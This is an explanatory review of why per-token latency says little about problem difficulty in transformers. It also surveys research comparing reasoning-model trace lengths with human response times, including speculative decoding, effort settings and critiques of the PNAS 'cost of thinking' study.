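A standard transformer does almost the same amount of computation for each token, because every token goes through the same layers and the matrices have the same dimensions whatever numbers they contain. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) calls this wasteful, because a common word in a predictable context needs far less processing than a rare one in an unusual sentence.

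The time it takes to read a model's weights from memory sets a minimum time per token, regardless of the content. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 chip reads about 2 terabytes per second from its main memory, so it needs at least 7 ms to read the weights once. This minimum is the same for completing "United States of" with "America" as for producing a token of the solution to an equation.

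Context length affects latency because the attention part of each layer compares the new token with all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a long text take somewhat longer. Many current models also divide part of each layer into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. But the number of experts per token is usually fixed, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the amount of computation they do stays the same from token to token.

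The logic of Donders and Sternberg therefore fails for the time per token. Even if a model has to carry for 47 + 38 but not for 41 + 38, it will take equally long to answer both in a single forward pass, because the carrying would happen in layers that run anyway.

Time per token reveals information about a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a method that learns from open models how latency rises with prompt length, then uses a closed model's latency to estimate its number of layers and weights, which are the same for every question.

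### Speculative decoding

The main exception is speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. This takes little longer than generating a single token, because reading the weights is the slow part. The large model keeps the proposed tokens before the first one that fails the check, then adds one of its own. The check is designed so that each possible output has exactly the same probability as it would without the draft model.

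Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, give a formula for the average number of tokens per pass. If the draft model proposes three tokens, and each has the same probability a of passing once the previous ones have passed, it becomes

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + a³

The expected number of tokens per pass is 2.95 when a is 0.8 and 1.88 when a is 0.5, so text that the draft model predicts well arrives faster. In one test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.00 tokens per pass for coding and 2.04 for role-play.

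In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) divided ten benchmarks into halves by entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With one draft model, Qwen3-8B generated 694 tokens per second on the more predictable, lower-entropy half and 425 on the other.

These speeds do not measure difficulty, because a problem can be hard for a model even when most of the solution it writes is predictable code. The most predictable of the ten benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems, while a set of ordinary chat questions was in the less predictable half.

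Predictability is only part of the explanation, because the speed depends on whether the draft model and the large model agree. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, examined nearly 100,000 draft tokens and found only a weak correlation between entropy and acceptance, from −0.15 to −0.20 depending on the task type. Chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. The draft model can also get worse as a response goes on. In a test on mathematics problems, *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports a drop from 3.7 tokens per pass in the first 10,000 tokens to 1.5 in the last 10,000. Someone timing the tokens might mistake this slowdown for a sign that the large model had reached the hard part of the problem.

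These timing patterns can still reveal a lot about the content of a question without showing how hard it was. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the number of tokens that arrived after each pass to try to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a low temperature, they were right between 78% and 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing.

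Outsiders should assume a commercial service may be using speculative decoding. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that the technique doubles the throughput of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token if 80% of the draft tokens are accepted, which makes it hard for providers to compete without it.

### Early exit and adaptive depth

Some systems reduce the large model's own computation on certain tokens. In early exit, the model stops partway through its layers when it meets a criterion, such as enough confidence in its provisional prediction. The time per token shows how soon the model met the criterion, which partly depends on how strict the engineers made it. Researchers with access to the layers can follow the provisional predictions directly. A related method, FlexiDepth, adds a small network that sets how many layers each token goes through. According to *Depth-Wise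 Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), FlexiDepth uses few layers for repetitive or formulaic tokens and more for uncertain tokens or those that involve computation.

Models with adaptive depth run the same block of layers repeatedly. *LT2* (2026) describes a version that stops early on tokens whose internal vectors have settled and continues with those still changing. The number of repetitions is probably the closest thing inside a language model to the stages Sternberg was trying to count.

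Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, tested whether this number tracks difficulty. They trained small models on arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations, and the models learned to use more repetitions for longer expressions without being given difficulty labels. They also adapted a larger model for school mathematics word problems, but it didn't use more repetitions for harder problems. As difficulty increased across three levels, one version's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 24.1% and then 5.8%, while its average number of repetitions hardly changed (6.06, 6.00 and 5.98).

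Moosa and colleagues also compared two ways of setting the number of repetitions. One version set it in advance from a shallow first pass over each token, and the other determined after each repetition whether to continue. On a task that required tracing dependencies through a network, the first version's number mostly tracked how many links a point had, while the second's tracked the progress of the search much more closely. Pylyshyn's objection applies to the first version because its number is an estimate of how much work a token should need, whereas the second version's number is closer to a by-product of the work.

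Adaptive computation doesn't always affect the total time. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) let a network choose which tokens certain layers process, but fixed the number of tokens in advance, so the total computation stayed the same. LongCat-Flash, a model released by the Chinese company Meituan, does vary its computation. Some of its experts return their input unchanged, and the model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion weights on a token, depending on how many of these experts it selects (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). Most language models, though, spend a fixed amount of computation per token.

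### What outsiders can see

Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can switch off speculative decoding, process one request at a time and time each phase separately. Users of a closed model have much less control, but many services stream the response as the model generates it, so users can time the first token and the gaps between later ones. *Mirage* (2026) attributes the wait for the first token mostly to queueing and reading the prompt, and the gaps mostly to generation. If the model first writes a hidden reasoning trace, the wait for the first visible token also includes the time spent on the trace.

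The gaps between tokens are unreliable too. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that the services running DeepSeek and GPT models sometimes sent many tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3 also answered noticeably faster when asked the same question again shortly afterwards, probably because the service had saved its processing of the prompt. Repeating a prompt to average out noise, as psychologists do with trials, can therefore change the latency being measured.

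Token counts avoid these problems if the provider reports them correctly. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the length of the text that models returned in 2025 with the number of tokens their providers charged for. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Google's Gemini models returned about one character per token, which suggests that the reasoning text was condensed. For OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's, the visible text didn't get longer as the number of charged tokens rose, so users apparently saw only a summary.

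Some of the reported counts were wrong for this purpose. Anthropic's models returned the number of tokens in the summarised trace, and a few other models reported more reasoning tokens than the whole response contained. When a count failed its checks and the trace was hidden, Nous Research estimated it from the bill:

reasoning tokens = billed tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1)

A response with 1,000 billed tokens and an answer of 310 characters, or about 100 tokens, would contain about 900 reasoning tokens. This estimate depends on the provider billing honestly and on the average number of characters per token, which varies between languages and types of text. Token probabilities would provide a separate check, but some providers withhold those as well.

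### Why researchers count tokens

Wall-clock time is the right measure of how long people wait. On a lightly loaded service, it can also support a rough estimate of how much hidden text a model generated. Claiming that one question was harder for the model than another takes much more evidence. The researcher has to at least rule out differences in server load, prompt caching and speculative decoding. In a standard transformer, the remaining time is mostly the token count multiplied by a constant.

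Counting the tokens is easier and more accurate. Wang and colleagues did this even though they were studying delays in conversation. Because hardware and software vary so much, they divided the number of generated tokens by a constant 100 tokens per second and reported the result as latency. Anyone with the same model and settings can repeat the measurement on a different computer.

Reasoning token counts are hard to compare between models. On one algebra problem, DeepSeek-R1 generated 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated 268, partly because gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result less often. Within one model, each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the count measures how much computation the model did before answering.

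## Reasoning-trace length compared with human response times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found that problems that took people longer also led to longer reasoning traces, measured in tokens, from large reasoning models. Their paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, appeared in PNAS in November 2025 and prompted three critical letters, three replies and several new experiments within a year.

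### The seven-task comparison

De Varda and colleagues timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They used DeepSeek-R1 for the main analysis, then repeated it with five other open-weight reasoning models.

The table's figures for the first six tasks come from Hu and Wang (2026), *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and those for the seventh come from Wang (2026), *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*.

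| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 people (both arithmetic tasks) |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | as above |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Formal logic (are these statements consistent?) | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning (if A is above B and B is above C …) | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning about short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC puzzles | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

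In an ARC puzzle, people see pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

For each task, the researchers correlated the logarithm of the average human response time on a problem with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. A few problems have much higher values than the rest on both measures, and taking logarithms keeps them from dominating the correlation. On a log scale, going from 5 seconds to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The correlation therefore measures how consistently a proportionally longer trace goes with a proportionally longer response time, but not how much longer. It could be perfect even if doubling the trace length went with only a 5% increase in human response time.

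DeepSeek-R1's correlations within the tasks averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in log response times (0.57² = 0.32). When the researchers averaged the times and token counts over each of the seven tasks, the correlation between the averages was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

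### Seven averages

The correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven data points. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the usual 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.80 to almost 1. The bigger problem is that the tasks differ in many ways besides how much reasoning they need. A sum is a few characters long and has a short answer, while an ARC puzzle contains several grids and people answer it by filling in another one. In Wang's analysis, even the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid. Anything that is low for sums and high for ARC puzzles, such as the number of words in the problem or the number of clicks in the answer, will correlate with both response time and trace length.

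The seven tasks also amount to fewer than seven independent tests, because two of them are arithmetic in different notations. The correlation also depends a good deal on which tasks the researchers included. Hu and Wang left out ARC and ran the other six tasks on two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89, with a confidence interval, based on six points, of roughly 0.28 to 0.99. Because they also used different models, we can't attribute the whole drop from 0.97 to leaving out ARC.

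The traces in that experiment were shortest for arithmetic, followed by syllogisms, formal logic and relational reasoning, and longest for intuitive reasoning. It is a little odd that questions people can answer by intuition produced longer traces than formal logic. However, each intuitive question comes with a short story, which people have to read and which a model may summarise before it gets to the question. Having to process these stories could explain the order at least as well as differences in the reasoning required.

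### Reading time

The correlations within tasks are better evidence, because all the problems in a task have the same format. But the problems still vary in length, and Arthur (2026) measured how much this matters in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Each of Arthur's 160 problems gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one of them, a man works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

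The 120 participants each solved 40 problems. The problems were only 19 to 70 words long, but their length correlated with response time at 0.67, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation. Problem length could therefore make trace length correlate with human response time. If trace length correlated with problem length at 0.6, for example, it would correlate with response time at about 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40 from this alone.

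Arthur therefore used partial correlations. This means predicting each problem's response time and trace length from the problem's length alone, then subtracting the predictions from the actual values. The correlation between the two sets of differences shows whether problems that take people unusually long for their length also have unusually long traces.

Reasoning-trace length correlates moderately with human response times even after accounting for reading time. The partial correlation was 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.41 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The lowest among the seven reasoning models was 0.23, for Qwen3-32B. All seven correlations were statistically significant.

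DeepSeek-V3's correlation of 0.20 is more surprising, because it isn't a reasoning model. Arthur got it to write out its working by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The difference between V3 and R1 wasn't significant, but the test appears to treat the two correlations as independent although both use the same human response times, so it could have missed a real difference. Wang found a clearer contrast on the ARC puzzles, where the rank correlation with human response times was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for V3. Whether a model needs training in reasoning to show the human pattern may depend on the task.

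Arthur chose abductive problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are. A model could learn that syllogisms with "some A are not B" are harder than those with "all A are B", and write more whenever it sees the harder form. Two explanations of a story contain no such cue, but a model could still recognise that they are about equally plausible and have learned to discuss close calls at length. That would be a more sophisticated version of the behaviour Pylyshyn attributed to people in imagery experiments, who know that a longer journey should take longer and time their responses to match.

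Arthur also ran three of the models 25 times on each problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaged the trace lengths. The partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The increase for DeepSeek-R1, from about 0.33 to 0.37, wasn't significant. Arthur suggests that randomness helps because it lets a model explore several lines of reasoning. But the original figures came from a single run without randomness, so the comparison changes both the randomness and the number of runs. The length of a single trace is a noisy measure, and averaging 25 of them would probably raise the correlation anyway. The human times were already averages over about 30 people.

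The models also tended to fail on the same problems as people. Participants were right 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and hadn't memorised the answers. That may be right, but with two options, 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing. Some of these problems may have a debatable official answer, in which case people and models could both be marked wrong without sharing any weakness.

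### Judgements without a correct answer

Another way to deal with problem length is to keep it nearly constant while varying the difficulty. Davidson (2026) did this with content moderation in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*. In the study, 1,854 American adults chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts differed in slurs, topics, authors, replies and numbers of likes.

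Davidson expected a choice between two posts to be easy when one contained a much more offensive slur than the other, because the slurs alone could decide it. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained any, the choice would depend on other features. People took about 31% longer on these matched pairs than on the rest, and the models used between 51% and 306% more reasoning tokens. Summaries of the traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of the matched pairs and 78% of the others. They also mentioned the number of likes more often for matched pairs.

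This is better evidence than a correlation across existing problems, because Davidson set the difficulty in advance and assigned it at random. There were also no correct answers for the models to have memorised. How closely the trace length followed human response time, though, depended enormously on how many decisions Davidson averaged together:

| Decisions averaged together | Number of groups | Correlation (six models) | Highest possible correlation |
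|---|---|---|---|
| None (single pairs) | n/a | 0.15–0.19 | n/a |
| Same slurs, topics and users | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

The last column is a noise ceiling, estimated by randomly splitting the human data in each group in half and checking how well the average response times of the two halves agree. If the halves don't agree, no model can predict the averages well. The models came close to the ceiling at every level, so most of what they failed to predict in the smaller groups was noise. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Averaging therefore raises the correlation only if the groups differ in something that affects both people and models, which in this case was mainly the slurs.

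Averaging probably had the same effect on de Varda and colleagues' seven tasks, removing most of the noise and leaving only the large differences between tasks. A correlation of 0.97 between task averages is therefore compatible with a much weaker relationship between individual problems. The average correlation of 0.57 better indicates whether trace length tracks the difficulty of a particular question. Trace length was a poor guide to a single human decision about a single pair of posts.

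The effects also differ in size. In Davidson's experiment, a 1% longer trace went with a human response time only 0.09% to 0.28% longer. Even at the top of that range, a trace twice as long corresponds to a human response time only about 21% longer. The models' trace lengths mostly fell into a short cluster and a long one, while human response times had a single peak. Davidson points out that a single process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce two clusters, so they are not necessarily a sign of separate fast and slow modes.

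Lee and Lai used trace length in a version of the Implicit Association Test for reasoning models. In the human version, people sort words into categories using two keys. They usually respond faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, and psychologists use the difference to measure how strongly people associate the categories. Davidson notes that reasoning models use more tokens when a pairing goes against a common association.

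For people, the usual explanation is that the unfamiliar pairing interferes with a habit. Something similar could happen in a model, because a pairing that is rare in the training text conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. But developers also train models to be careful about stereotypes. A model asked about gender and careers may generate a paragraph on whether the question is biased. That would lengthen the trace without showing that the association was hard to override. Caution could even make the trace longer for the stereotypical pairing, if the model objected to that pairing and accepted the other one. Flowers and insects are a useful control because questions about them are unlikely to trigger this caution.

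### Successful and failed attempts

Wang separates difficulty registration, which is whether a person or model spends more time or tokens on harder problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how they distribute further work once a problem has turned out to be hard. Wang does this because a correlation between difficulty and time spent across exam questions wouldn't distinguish two students who both spend longer on the hard ones, even if one gives up on a question after ten minutes and the other fills four pages and still gets it wrong.

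Wang examined both in de Varda and colleagues' data, mainly on the ARC puzzles. (The human dataset for these is called H-ARC.) To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang used a regression, which in simplified form is:

log(duration) = puzzle + solver + β × success

Duration is response time for people and trace length for models. The "puzzle" term allows some puzzles to take longer than others, and the "solver" term does the same for models. Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so β measures how much longer successful attempts are than failed ones on the same puzzle.

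For people, β was +0.24, so successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. For the reasoning models, β was −0.23, so failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than successful ones. When Wang analysed people and models together, the slopes differed even more, by 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.81).

This pattern is not visible in the raw human data. Across all the puzzles, people's successful and failed attempts took almost equally long. Successful attempts take longer on any given puzzle, but easy puzzles are both quicker and more likely to be solved, which roughly cancels out the difference.

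Giving up early seems to explain only part of the human result, because many people worked hard and still failed. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, β fell by about half, to 0.125.

The result for the models is less secure because the dataset contains only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so when Wang compares a failed trace with a successful one for the same puzzle, they come from different models. The "solver" term adjusts for each model's average trace length, but not for other differences between models, such as a tendency of the weaker models to write especially long traces on the hardest puzzles. Successes were also rare. QwQ-32B failed 380 of its 400 puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of the 298 for which it had a scorable answer. Running one model many times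 on each puzzle would show whether its own failures are longer than its own successes.

The pattern was similar for the intuitive-reasoning stories, although the human slope wasn't significant by itself. For relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analysed people and models separately, but the models' slope became negative in the joint analysis. Both results are weak evidence because each model made only five to eight errors on that task.

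Wang explains the difference in terms of when it pays to continue. On this account, a rational solver keeps going as long as

expected improvement from one more step > cost of that step

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth £1 to you and another minute would raise your chance of success by five percentage points. That minute is worth 5p, so it makes sense to stop if your time is worth more. Training that rewarded correct answers and penalized extra tokens little or not at all would give a model no comparable incentive to stop. Training could also have rewarded some features of long responses, whether or not they helped with the answer.

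The text of the traces fits this account reasonably well. Failed ARC traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length, and failed relational-reasoning traces were more repetitive. But neither finding shows that the extra tokens were wasted. A model that always keeps reasoning when it hasn't found an answer will produce some very long failures, but may still solve more problems than one that stops early.

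### Similar costs and shared mechanisms

In a letter published in PNAS in 2026, Marin Dujmović objected that similar patterns of effort don't imply similar mechanisms. By Hu and Wang's account, the letter compared a bird with a car. One could fill in the analogy by noting that both take longer over a longer journey, so their times for a hundred journeys might correlate almost perfectly. We could learn about the distances from that correlation, but nothing about how wings or engines work.

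De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing an empirical regularity that deserves an explanation. They placed their claim at the "rational" level, which is close to Marr's computational level, rather than the algorithmic one. On this account, the same problems require more work from people and models because of how the problems are structured, whatever procedure each uses. MIT News had been bolder, describing the match as one way in which reasoning models are "thinking like humans", though it added that the researchers still wanted to know whether models and brains represent information similarly.

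Dujmović's objection shows decisively that similar patterns in human response times and trace lengths don't imply a shared algorithm. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two under almost any procedure, so finding that people take longer and models write more for three numbers hardly favours one procedure over another. The reply leaves the authors with a weaker claim, which Arthur's and Davidson's results support. But the regularity may have a source other than a shared structure of difficulty. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have learned from training examples to write more about harder problems, and Hu questions in a letter whether the traces reflect the amount of computation at all.

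Sums that require a carry are a better test of the procedure, and Hu and Wang compared them with sums that don't. People were significantly slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. With digits, gpt-oss-120b also wrote significantly longer traces for sums with a carry, while gpt-oss-20b reproduced the effect less well. This similarity to people is more specific than a general tendency to write more about harder problems. Still, writing out the carry as a separate step would by itself make a trace longer. The extra tokens would then be evidence that the model uses a column-by-column method in the text, but not of how it adds two digits within a forward pass, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a method more like turning the hand of a clock.

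*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* (2025) compares the content of models' traces with human reasoning. It reports that people use more abstraction and conceptual processing, whereas models tend to list surface details. On loosely defined problems, models fell back on rigid step-by-step processing, even though more varied approaches were associated with success. Trace length may not reveal these differences, because a system that lists every possibility and one that finds the right abstraction could both take longer on a harder problem.

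Human response times can also help identify where the mechanisms differ. In 2025, Nicholas Budny and colleagues compared them with the accuracy of models that take images as input. They used tasks that seem to require people to process a picture one step at a time, such as counting objects and mentally rotating shapes, and treated human response time as an estimate of how much serial processing each item needed. The models were less accurate on items that took people longer, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a visual counterpart to this serial processing. They didn't need to assume that people and models work alike, or that a token corresponds to any amount of human time. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, people took several seconds longer when an object was rotated by 180 degrees, but they still nearly always answered correctly. A model that does well at small angles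 and fails at large ones is probably not doing whatever people do in those extra seconds.

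## Whether instructions and training set the length of the trace

Trace length could correlate with problem difficulty because a model needs more tokens for hard problems, or because it has learned to write more about problems that look hard. To help separate these explanations, researchers can lengthen or shorten traces while keeping the problems the same, and compare models with different training. If a long trace contains work the model needs, removing that work should lower accuracy. If trace length tracks difficulty, harder problems should still have longer traces when an instruction shortens all of them.

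### Removing the trace

Vankov and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on six of de Varda and colleagues' seven tasks under five effort conditions, including the model's low, medium and high settings and one with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if trace length correlated with human response times because the model and people reason similarly, adding tokens should have improved the model's performance and removing them should have impaired it.

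They also compared sums with one-digit numbers to sums with two-digit numbers, using 12 of the original sums. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model generated about the same number of tokens for both. This fits their suggestion that models have learned from training examples to write more about harder problems, whether or not a given problem requires the extra tokens.

They compare the case with Centaur, a language model trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. Its developers thought it had great potential for guiding theories of cognition. Some of Vankov's co-authors later gave it a digit-span test, which measures how long a string of digits someone can repeat from memory. People usually manage about seven digits, but Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake.

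Removing the trace is the most informative of the five conditions because it shows that gpt-oss-120b didn't need a trace for most of these problems, so the trace's length can't measure necessary work. The conditions with extra effort are less informative. Someone who has worked out 7 + 5 won't become more accurate with another minute, but their response times still depend on the sum. The length of an unnecessary trace can also reflect difficulty, like the pauses of the child who has memorised the sums but pretends to count.

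De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length captures important aspects of a problem's complexity. According to Hu and Wang, they compared easier sums with harder ones: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. They also addressed the complaint that models write at length about trivial sums such as 2 + 2. Even the easiest sum may produce a minimum amount of text, and harder sums may add to it. This would happen if a model always restated the question and checked its answer.

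### Correlations at different effort levels

Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation with human response times depends on the effort setting, and found that it was nearly the same at all three settings. On the transformed scale they used for averaging, the mean correlation was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. It did not rise with effort, as it might if more computation reflected the difficulty of a problem better. It also did not peak at medium effort, as it might if the model reasoned too little at the low setting and too much at the high one.

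They conclude that training determines how a model distributes tokens across problems, while the effort setting only limits the total. They compare this to a skilled person who, given more time for a problem, tends to reason in much the same way. They also take the correlation's stability as evidence that it is not a coincidence, because a correlation between two unrelated processes shouldn't survive an intervention.

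The effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On both arithmetic tasks, traces averaged about the same length at high and low effort. The differences were larger for formal logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length of the traces.

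The statistical tests don't settle whether effort has an effect. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The values for the three pairs of effort levels were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data are about 2.4 times as likely if effort has no effect as if it has one (1/0.42 = 2.4). Researchers conventionally call evidence moderate only when this ratio is at least three. Each test used 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks, and four of those pairs came from arithmetic, where there was almost no change to detect.

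A correlation can also miss important changes in how strongly trace length depends on difficulty. For example, a model might use 100, 200 and 400 tokens on three increasingly difficult problems at low effort, and 100, 400 and 1,600 at high effort. The token counts rise much faster at high effort, but their logarithms rise in equal steps in both cases, so the logarithms' correlation with human response times is the same. Borst and colleagues would have detected such a change in their study of mental rotation because they compared slopes.

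Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are stronger. They repeated the reply's four comparisons with sums in digits and in words, for two models at three effort levels, for 48 comparisons in all. In 47 of them, the harder sums, which also take people longer, had longer traces on average. Effort hardly affected the arithmetic traces, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times. Getting 16 out of 16 would still be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for the same sums appearing in several comparisons.

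Part of this could come from the length of the question, since it takes more text to restate three numbers than two, or long numbers than short ones. A carry is a better test because it doesn't make the question longer. When Hu and Wang pooled the two models, the carry effect was not statistically significant for sums written in digits (p ≈ 0.08), although gpt-oss-120b showed the effect when analyzed separately.

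Hu and Wang's results for digit count can be reconciled with those of Vankov and colleagues, who found similar token counts for one and two digits, because Hu and Wang's total of 47 out of 48 counts only the direction of each difference, not its size. If traces averaged 60 tokens for one-digit sums and 63 for two-digit sums, Hu and Wang would record a success, and Vankov and colleagues could reasonably call the numbers similar. The one exception among the 48 also involved digit count: at high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote almost equally long traces for one-digit and two-digit sums written in words. The most likely explanation is that a second digit lengthens the traces slightly and slows people down more. Trace length would then help to rank sums by difficulty, but a given number of tokens wouldn't correspond to a fixed amount of human time.

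### Effort settings on other tasks

Effort settings can change trace length far more than they did in Hu and Wang's experiment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected risk estimates from many models at effort levels from none to maximum. Within each model, the effort level correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Using ten times as many tokens did not change the central estimate but slightly widened the range around it.

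*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports an even larger effect for GPT-5. In one condition, its reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. The paper also reports an effect of nudges, which are changes in how someone presents the options, such as marking one as the default. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, at the same effort level. The extra tokens may have gone into evaluating the nudge. Someone who used trace length to measure the difficulty of the choice would conclude that the default had made it much harder.

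Hu and Wang's idea that the effort setting works as a ceiling therefore doesn't apply to reasoning models in general, and it may not quite fit gpt-oss either. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave both gpt-oss models graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. They could identify the effort setting with 70% accuracy from the first 64 tokens of a trace, so the setting changes how traces begin, which a simple limit on total length would not do.

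### Stopping two runs at the same point

A shorter trace might mean that a model makes more progress per token, or only that it stops sooner. To tell which, Carlon and colleagues cut off two runs on the same question at the same number of tokens. They then closed the reasoning and read the model's probabilities for the answer letters.

They first cut off the high-effort run of gpt-oss at the point where a low- or medium-effort run had finished by itself. The lower-effort runs gave correct answers more often, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. This comparison favours lower effort because it stops when the lower-effort run has an answer ready, which makes lower effort look much more efficient.

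They therefore also stopped every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort was again ahead, mainly because of questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. These questions contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead, while questions where neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish. The effort setting mostly affected when the model committed to an answer, so two runs on the same question can differ greatly in length even though the question is equally hard.

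Stopping early also affects token probabilities. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort runs at the same point. A wrong answer at the end of a short trace can therefore look extremely confident.

These experiments don't show what the tokens contribute before the model stops. Two of the same researchers had studied this earlier with other colleagues. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, generated complete traces with five models, fed back the first tenth, the first two tenths and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without a trace to 49–73% with all of it. They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

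| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length alone had almost no effect, and the benefit came mainly from text about the question. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that traces are only a learned style. They don't contradict the result with the trace removed, though, because Vankov and colleagues used much easier problems, most of which gpt-oss-120b could evidently solve without a trace. Whether a trace contains necessary work depends on how hard the problems are for the model being tested.

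A longer trace isn't always better, even on hard problems. Ballon and colleagues found that on 7% to 11% of the GPQA questions, the models answered correctly without a trace but incorrectly after a full one. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on several competition mathematics problems rose with trace length to a peak, then fell. The model always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, whatever the trace length, and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits.

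### Announced limits and time pressure

Stating a token limit in the prompt is a rough way to apply Pylyshyn's penetrability test to a model. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and stated limits between 512 and 16,384 tokens.

The prompt shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit it stated made little difference. With a limit 32 times as high, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew by only 5%, from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Traces grew by about 1% each time the limit doubled, whereas they would have doubled too if the model had used the limit as a target. Only 1.9% of the traces on GPQA Diamond stayed within the tightest limit.

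The model had encoded the limit, since the researchers could recover the exact number from its internal vectors at the end of the prompt with more than 90% accuracy. Once the reasoning had started, they could mostly do no better than chance. Borst and colleagues' participants likewise changed their overall speed without matching the rotation they had just watched.

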